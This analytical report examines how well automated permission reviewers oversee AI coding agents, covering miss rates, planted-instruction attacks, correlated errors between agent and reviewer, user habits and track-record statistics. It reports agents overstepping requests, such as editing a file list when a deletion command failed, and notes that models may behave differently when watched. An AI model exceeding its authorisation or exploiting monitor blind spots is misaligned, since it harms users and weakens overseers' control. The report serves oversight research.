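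A reviewer can often tell from the command itself that an action is dangerous, but to judge whether the user permitted it, the reviewer has to work out what the user's request covers. In the online-shop experiment, the model supervisors were better at noticing trouble than at fixing it. A reviewer that only blocks actions doesn't have to fix anything, but it still needs to know what the user wanted. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change that helped more than it hurt.

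Codex's reviewer can make a different mistake because it weighs permission against risk. According to OpenAI, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions automatically, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them. Such a reviewer may correctly judge that nobody authorised an action and still approve it because the damage looks small.

### Results from attacks and real sessions

Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether auto mode would block them. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

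Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% may be too low, because it includes the attacks Anthropic used to improve the classifier. It also isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, drawn from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

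The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. Some users choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even when the two kinds of review work equally well.

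The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose users run 1,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each group contain serious harm. The pipeline flags all of these, along with 89 harmless sessions under manual approval and 244 under auto mode. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions (6/95) and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions (6/250), even though the underlying rate of harm is the same. A better test would assign the mode at random and look for harm in all sessions, including those the pipeline didn't flag.

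Customer reports are weaker evidence. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure, because at the published false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### When the request is ambiguous

The strongest evidence against relying on auto mode comes from AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services and remove stored files. The requests ranged from one that named a single job to one that said the stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers "could use attention". Each task had a fixed list of items the agent was allowed to change.

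Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81%. File edits accounted for 51 of these misses, because Claude Code allowed edits in the project folder without review. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing a stored file, it sometimes edited the list of files directly. The test folders contained records that controlled the simulated services, so the lack of review mattered more than it would in a project folder containing only source code.

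The classifier also did badly on the actions it reviewed. It blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so overall it couldn't tell them apart. For branches, where every deletion went through the classifier, it missed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions.

Anthropic's published miss rate of 17% was measured on overreach in real sessions, where the requests were not written to be ambiguous. Ji and colleagues say the two figures are not directly comparable, and they tested an early version of auto mode.

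In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of the unauthorised actions it received, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. The comparable figure for Claude Code in the first study is 70%, which excludes unreviewed edits. It isn't clear that Claude Code's reviewer improved, because the retest included only 24 unauthorised actions by Claude Code, and the number missed varied from 10 to 16 when the researchers repeated the reviewer's decisions.

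The retest also suggests why the miss rates were so high. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose files. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the reviewer had no way to know that.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as the owner and the project, and submitted the same actions again:

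| | Unauthorised actions missed: original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With stronger models as reviewers, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

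The missing rules don't fully excuse the mistakes of Claude Code's reviewer. Anthropic's policy treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the reviewer should block actions when a request is vague. But applying this policy strictly would stop even more legitimate work, and the reviewer was already blocking more than a third of authorised actions.

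Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When the agents reran the tasks with the added sentence, none of the 384 runs included an unauthorised action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key. Real users may not think of every limit, or may not know that a colleague's files are in the same folder.

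Some errors remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk. Most of its explanations mentioned that the action was small or reversible. It blocked all 46 actions it rated as poorly authorised and high-risk.

The retest also measured how hiding tool results affected reviewers' accuracy. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. When several models took the same test with the limits stated, they missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations with tool results hidden and 4% with them shown. Yang and colleagues did not test planted instructions in the reviewer's input, so their study can't show whether the benefit of restoring tool results outweighs the risk of such instructions.

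### Shared blind spots

A reviewer adds less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Claude Code usually has one Claude model review another, and in the retest Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture. Models trained in similar ways may, for example, both assume that "old branches" includes those on the server.

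Suppose the agent and the reviewer each misread 10% of requests. They would both misread the same 1% of requests if their errors were unrelated, and the same 10% if their errors were identical. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models judging the same factual claims. At that correlation, both would misread about 3.3% of requests, more than three times the rate for unrelated errors.

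Using a reviewer from another developer helps, but the same study found that it does not remove the shared blind spot. The evidence each reviewer receives matters too. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes three models that all read the same invoice email before approving a payment, and counts them as one monitor. In the branch case, a second model that reads only "clean up old branches" has no more information than the first. A program that looks up who last worked on each branch would add new information.

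An agent is likely to be a worse judge of its own actions than a separate reviewer, even one that runs on a similar model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models judge the same action more favourably when it appears to be their own.

### Limiting access instead

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he objected in an August 2026 post that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He worries most about planted instructions, because a command that looks like routine setup can run harmful code that the reviewer never sees. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

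An 11% miss rate is more worrying if an agent keeps trying. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, so the agent can make three attempts before a person steps in. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³). The real figure could be lower, since a classifier that blocks one attempt will probably block a similar one.

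Anthropic's best result against planted instructions came from a test it commissioned, in which 0% of attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against its latest models, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. The automated reviewer made more difference for Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review.

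Willison asked for independent confirmation of these results, and a later outside test was less reassuring. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that attacks on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded in 60–80% of runs. Each rate comes from only five runs, which is enough to show that auto mode can fail but too few to estimate how often.

Access limits don't depend on the reviewer's judgement, but an agent whose account can't delete remote branches can't delete the ones the user wants gone either. Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. The two methods work well together because access limits can rule out the worst outcomes and a reviewer can check the remaining actions. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first.

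### Decisions that stay with people

An agent has the clearest reason to ask a person when only the user knows what a request means, but agents often don't ask. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine requests, most of them vague in some way. In 56–68% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Auto mode may make this worse because it encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. The user can prevent some guesses by stating whose branches the request covers, or by telling the agent to ask before choosing.

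Other decisions involve a conflict between people's interests. Deleting an old branch might tidy the project for one developer and destroy another's unfinished experiment. An automated reviewer can identify the conflict, but the people involved have to decide whose needs come first. Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed personally make decisions that affect colleagues. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro checks every code review the agent writes before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, so they show only how satisfied customers use it.

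Someone also has to answer for the result. If the agent deletes a colleague's work, the classifier can't explain the decision to the colleague or make up for the loss. The Gusto engineer told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That responsibility reduces risk only if it leads the person to look carefully.

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, even though it found that people caught few dangerous commands. This advice makes sense if the person reviews a few important actions, has time to examine them and knows the system well enough to spot facts the classifier lacks.

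Claude Code users can set an "ask" rule to require their approval for a chosen kind of command, even in auto mode. But Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the classifier, and the first matching rule determines the outcome. The person's review therefore appears to replace the automated one, which could make the action less safe if the person is inattentive. An agent can also bypass the rule by accident, since a rule for commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match the same push written with an extra option in the middle. A restriction on the server would stop the push however the agent wrote it.

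## How does supervision loosen in practice?

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so users who wanted fewer prompts had to change its settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how these choices varied with users' experience. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models.

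### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic tracked whole Claude Code sessions and counted how many each account had run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions in full auto-approve, where the agent acts without manual approval, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

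Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from being in the loop to being on the loop. New users approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the prompt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The two trends are averages over all users, so they don't show that the people who auto-approve are also the ones who interrupt. The shift to auto-approval is also unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose all sessions have equally many turns, users interrupt at one fixed rate in auto-approved sessions and another in the rest, and experience changes only the share of sessions that are auto-approved. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and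 only 1% in the others, which is possible but a very wide gap.

Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. The technology news site The Decoder reported the same figures and wrote in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

### Other explanations for the same curves

Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input under any style of supervision. Anthropic raises this possibility, and its data offer some support, since users interrupted more often on complex tasks. Comparing new and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty would help settle the question, but the published curves combine all tasks.

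The curves may also reflect who keeps using the product. Suppose 1,000 people start, and 200 always auto-approve while 800 never do. If 150 of the first group and 225 of the second stay, auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody has changed their habits. The users at the far end of the curve are unusual. The study covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

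Those users also had newer models and a better product in their later sessions, so they may have loosened control because the agent improved. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so some users may just have taken time to find the setting they would have preferred from the start.

Following the same people over time, on similar tasks and with the same model, would separate these explanations. The study is good evidence that heavy users auto-approve more, but weaker evidence that they still monitor the agent when they do, because that depends on the reasons for the extra interruptions.

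### Why agents stop and users interrupt

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
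| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

If the 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the listed reasons, although these cover only 68% of interruptions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found a similar pattern. 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Users therefore seem to step in more often to steer the work than to prevent harm.

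Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* found that users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked in public coding sessions, with interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and questions in about 3%. The two studies may count questions differently. *SWE-chat*'s example of a clarification is a call to a dedicated question tool, and counting only those calls would miss questions in the agent's ordinary messages. Its users are also early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and 16% of the sessions come from the logging company's own project.

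Users in SWE-chat made most of their corrections after the agent had finished. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Correcting afterward works for code a user can still revise, but it is too late for an irreversible action.

### Less human involvement in complex work

On the public API, Anthropic could examine single tool calls but not whole sessions. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks involve more steps, and that experienced users may be more likely to set complex tasks.

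These figures are upper limits, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But a customer may review the work later, where Anthropic can't observe it. Complex work isn't necessarily dangerous, and only 0.8% of actions across the whole sample appeared irreversible.

Anthropic's own staff also intervened less between August and December 2025. Their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is the study's best evidence that people loosened control because the agent had improved. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention count covers all sessions, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. The fall is consistent with the rise in the share of turns that experienced users interrupted, because a session with fewer turns can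 contain fewer interventions even if users interrupt a larger share of them.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. All three companies sell agents and benefit if customers delegate more.

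One sign of looser supervision is that the longest stretches of uninterrupted agent work are getting longer. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that more capable models were not the only cause, since they should have produced a jump at each release.

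Later data from Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* do show such a jump. Among customers of Jellyfish, a software analytics company, the longest turns with Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. Users may have been exploring what the new model could do, so the spike is only modest evidence against the overhang. Long turns are also a poor measure of autonomy. Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks.

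Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the other is the time the agent ran, so an agent that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would show no overhang.

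METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, so the model would fail half of such tasks. Whether a user is restricting an agent unnecessarily depends on how reliable the work needs to be. If the user can accept a wrong deletion only once in a thousand attempts, a 50% success rate doesn't justify ending checks.

The overhang claim would be weaker if results got worse as users gave agents more freedom. SWE-chat provides weak evidence that they do. Commits in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where the person and the agent wrote it together. But the projects may differ in other ways, and the share of code an agent writes doesn't measure how closely anyone watched it. A fairer test would give the same agent similar tasks under close and loose supervision and compare the errors that remain.

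### Loosening control through settings

Users also loosen supervision by writing permission rules, which allow a given type of command in all future sessions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules were far broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do nearly as much. A user who allows all Python programs might expect the agent to run tests, but it could also write a short script that deletes the remote branches, and no prompt would appear. It is unclear whether the percentages refer to all users or only to those with rules. If they refer to all users, nearly half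 had removed most of their protection. If they refer only to those with rules, about a quarter of all users had.

Other users turned the prompts off. At some point, 62% had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure includes people who did so only once, so the share of interactive sessions that start with the checks bypassed, 25% as mentioned earlier, better reflects regular practice.

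Someone who clicks "don't ask again" also creates a rule that stays in force after the decision. Unlike refusing a prompt, which requires considering only one command, this means deciding in advance about commands the agent hasn't yet proposed.

### When the default changes

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview in March 2026, first on its Team plan. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a middle option between approving every file change and skipping permissions altogether. Users had to switch it on, and Anthropic recommended running it in isolated environments.

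Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that auto mode had become the default that day for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had chosen a different default kept it, though Anthropic might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computation. The August announcement did not repeat the advice about isolated environments.

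On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who don't write code use these apps too. In August, the company had planned to extend the Claude Code default to its Enterprise plan and API within about a month. In the October update, it said only that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change.

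Anthropic justified the change by citing approval fatigue and the safety tests discussed in the previous section, but it also had commercial reasons. It says auto mode makes it practical to leave models running for hours, and that users on business plans who adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not have caused the increase, since busier teams may have adopted it sooner.

OpenAI leaves the automated reviewer in Codex off by default, although the agent already acts inside its sandbox without asking for approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that Codex and GitHub's command-line agent also let users extend one approval to a whole session or longer.

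Under the new default, a high rate of actions taken without manual approval no longer indicates that users have come to trust the agent. In February, users who stopped approving actions had chosen to do so, but since August a new subscriber can start with little manual approval and no experience of the agent.

### A reliable agent or tiresome checks?

Users may choose the same permission settings because they have watched an agent handle a kind of task well many times, or because they are tired of clicking through prompts. Salerno and colleagues found both reasons when they interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

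| Reported change in supervision | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Pay more attention when the work is important or risky | 70.1% |
| Pay less attention after the agent has performed reliably | 31.8% |
| Have become less careful about permission requests over time | 33.6% |
| Sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |

Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups overlap. The third row is also ambiguous, because someone may become less careful over time for either reason. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones. "So after that, I stopped caring," the interviewee said. Another described a three-hour deadline, which left less time for checking but did not make the agent any safer, and said, "I'm not going to read anything."

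Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. If people loosened control mainly because agents had proved reliable at certain kinds of work, the activity should matter more. Most of the rest of the variation was unexplained, and some of it may come from individuals treating activities differently. Still, habit or temperament seems to matter much more than the type of work. The very broad permission rules also suggest impatience, since an agent's success at running tests is no reason to let it run any Python program.

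In the survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to report approving actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to report using safeguards such as restricted access. The survey didn't measure whether they watched the agent more closely while it ran, as Anthropic's explanation would predict.

Developers who were aware of risks were not stricter either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they pay more attention to risky work. Both findings can hold because that question is about how one person treats different tasks, whereas Wu and colleagues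 compared different people. A developer may check deletions more carefully than file edits and still check both less carefully than a colleague does. Both surveys rely on self-reports.

Some people want fewer prompts even when they aren't tired or rushed. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for input. In a survey of 21 experienced users for the paper, 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to ask only when something risky or unexpected happened. Salerno and colleagues warn that such systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may be approving out of fatigue or because of a deadline.

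## What should an agent show before it is left alone?

Suppose an agent has deleted 300 old branches, each with the user's approval, and nobody has found a mistake. The user is tired of the prompts and wants to let the agent delete branches without asking. The clean record is a better reason to allow this than impatience, but it rules out less risk of future mistakes than it seems to.

### What a clean record rules out

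Assume that every deletion has the same chance *p* of being wrong, whatever happened with the others. The chance that *n* deletions in a row are all right is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, an agent would get through 300 deletions without a mistake only about 5% of the time. A higher failure rate would make such a record even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any large *n*, the bound is approximately:

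*p* ≤ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate could be far lower. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agent would need about 30,000 clean actions. That is about 500 coding sessions at the median of 59 tool calls mentioned earlier, but only if every tool call counts. An agent that deletes one branch per session would need 30,000 sessions to show the same rate for deletions, because reading files correctly is no evidence that it deletes the right branches.

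After one failure, an agent can still show a failure rate below 1%, but it needs about 470 actions instead of 300, because the bound on the rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

### Failures that nobody noticed

A record contains only the failures that someone noticed. If people notice a fraction *s* of them, the rate of noticed failures is *sp*, and a clean record shows only that *sp* is below 3/*n*. The bound on the true failure rate is therefore:

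*p* ≤ 3/(*sn*)

In Anthropic's test, people refused a share of only 0.136 of dangerous commands. If *s* had that value here, 300 apparently clean deletions would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 7.4%, or 22 wrong deletions that nobody had recognised. The catch rate comes from a different setting, so the result only illustrates how large the correction can be. In the branch case, *s* might be higher, because a colleague may later look for a missing branch. It could be close to zero for an agent that quietly leaks data. If nobody would ever notice a certain kind of failure, no number of apparently clean actions can put an upper limit on its rate.

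At that catch rate, 300 actions provide about as much evidence as 41 that someone checked perfectly. The user could learn more by choosing 100 past deletions at random and finding out who owned each branch and whether its work was in the main code. If this check catches 90% of failures, finding none in the 100 deletions would lower the bound to 3.3%.

### How long a record is long enough?

The alert threshold derived earlier, *C*/(*sL*), gives one answer, where *C* is the cost of an interruption and *L* the loss from the harm. The user can drop the prompt once the upper bound from the record falls below it:

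3/(*sn*) < *C*/(*sL*), which simplifies to *n* > 3*L*/*C*

The catch rate cancels out as long as it is the same for the record and for future prompts. A supervisor who misses more failures learns less from a clean record, but also prevents less harm by continuing to check actions before approving them.

| Loss from one failure | Clean actions needed if a prompt takes one minute |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 |
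| 10 hours | 1,800 |
| 1,000 hours | 180,000 |

A team could collect 30 clean actions in a day, but may never reach 180,000 for a single type of deletion. A track record can therefore justify leaving the agent alone far sooner when its mistakes would be minor and reversible than when they would be severe. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the agent is safe. If the supervisor is inattentive, passing may show only that the prompt was doing little good, and the team would then need a different safeguard.

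### What breaks the inference

The formula treats each action as a separate trial and assumes that future work will be like past work. Both assumptions may fail for an agent. If it deletes ten branches from one list, a wrong list can make all ten deletions wrong. If the 300 deletions came from 30 lists, they may be closer to 30 trials than to 300, and counting them as 30 would raise the bound from 1% to 10%.

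An agent's record can look too good if it leaves out the mistakes its supervisor stopped. If the user refused four mistaken deletions and the other 296 went well, there are no errors among the completed deletions. But the agent chose wrongly four times in 300, so the upper bound on its error rate is about 3%.

A company that tries many agents and keeps the ones with clean records has a similar problem. Among 100 agents that each fail on 1% of actions, about five would get through 300 actions without a failure. Those five are no better than the rest, so the company should test them again on new work before relying on them.

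An agent's record on past tasks can be irrelevant to new ones. An agent that has deleted only local branches has not shown that it can tell which branches on the server belong to colleagues. Summer Yue's email agent did well on a small test inbox before it deleted messages from the real one. An agent that has completed three hundred deletions without encountering an instruction planted by an attacker also has not shown how it would respond to one, and an attacker can keep trying until something works.

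Changes to the agent matter too. A new model may be better on average but still fail on something the old one handled well, and a new password can let a familiar command reach a shared server. The old record is still some evidence after such a change, but the formula can't determine how much. Some models can also recognise when someone is testing or watching them, so good behaviour under supervision may not carry over to unsupervised work.

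### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the practice began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It adds that the levels used for driving automation later showed that such scales can support regulation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for agents, based on the user's role.

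| Level | User's role | How it might look in the branch case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user picks the branches and asks the agent for the command |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent draw up the list together, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks the user which branches count as old |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but asks before deleting anything on the server |
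| 5 | Observer | The agent decides and deletes while the user monitors |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weaker one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. A team can therefore make an agent safer to leave alone by removing tools instead of adding prompts.

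However, a single level is too coarse for most agents. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and the tools, not on who authorised it. The same agent could reasonably be at level 5 for listing branches and level 4 for deleting them from the server.

The levels also describe the user's role but do not specify how much evidence an agent needs to move up. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing an agent's behaviour to other developers and agents. A certificate would have the same limits as any track record, and it could go out of date when the agent's model is replaced.

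### Granting independence by type of action

A safer approach is to grant independence to one type of action at a time, based on the record for that type. In the branch case, it could look like this:

| Type of action | At first | After a long enough clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Listing branches | The agent acts alone | No change |
| Deleting a local branch after saving a copy | The user approves each deletion | The agent acts alone, and the user checks a random sample |
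| Deleting a server branch that the team can easily restore | The user approves each deletion | The user reviews every deletion the same day, and later only a sample |
| Deleting the only copy of someone's work | The user approves each deletion | No change |

The last type still requires approval because no realistic record would be long enough to justify going without it. This rule should be enforced, not just given to the agent as an instruction.

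Sampling saves time but allows some failures to accumulate. If a reviewer checks a random fraction *q* of actions and catches a fraction *s* of the failures in the sample, an average of 1/(*qs*) failures will have occurred by the time the reviewer catches one. With a 10% sample and a 90% catch rate, that is about 11 failures. At those rates, a team should use sampling only for mistakes it can tolerate about 11 times. The sample must also be random, because a user who checks only deletions that look odd will miss bad deletions that look normal.

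Supervision has to be easy to restore. After a serious incident, the team should go back to approving that type of action and any others that could fail for the same reason. Once it has fixed the cause, it can start a new count. A change of model or tools requires less supervision than an incident does, if nothing has gone wrong. For reversible work, the team could review every action after it is taken until the agent has a new record.

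The team should choose these triggers in advance, because deciding whether to slow down is hardest under a deadline. It also needs supervisors who have kept in practice.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a schedule of this kind in medicine. On 5 October 2026, the state began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions. Patients answer health questions and scan their faces from five angles, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The system can then issue a prescription if treatment is appropriate.

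| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every side effect or case the system hands to a person | Not stated |

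This account comes from the company and largely matches the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Other accounts differ. For example, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last.

Before the system can move to the next stage, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The system must also never have missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block a prescription or send the patient to a physician.

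If each patient received one prescription, the true rate of serious adverse events could still be as high as 3% after 100 cases without one, or 0.6% after 500. It isn't clear whether the 500 patients include the first 100, but adding 100 more would lower the bound only to 0.5%. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance that none of the 500 patients would be seriously harmed. Ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 patients without serious harm, and ruling out one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

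These bounds assume that physicians hear about every serious reaction. If they heard about only half, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% even after 500 cases with no reported serious reactions. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins with patients, which should help, but a patient who stops using the app could still go unnoticed.

The agreement requirement is also weaker than it sounds when the sample is small. If physicians disagreed with 5 of 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. A system with a true disagreement rate of 8% would meet the 95% requirement about 18% of the time.

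Physicians disagree with each other, so a reviewer's disagreement with an AI doesn't necessarily mean the AI made an error. Utah therefore expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI alongside a measured rate of disagreement among human reviewers, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. In an older pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that, in early results, clinicians agreed with that system as often as with each other, and that most disagreements carried only mild risk.

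Nolla also tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL. That is enough to find fairly rare errors in the system's recommendations, if someone checked them well. The pilot adds evidence of how live patients respond to the treatment, which advance testing doesn't show.

The small numbers are easier to accept because the task is narrow. The system chooses from a fixed set of creams and other topical treatments for adults with mild to moderate acne. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer severe cases. The cases are therefore fairly similar, which suits the formula. A coding agent with access to a shared server can take a far wider range of actions, so 500 clean actions would show much less about the next one.

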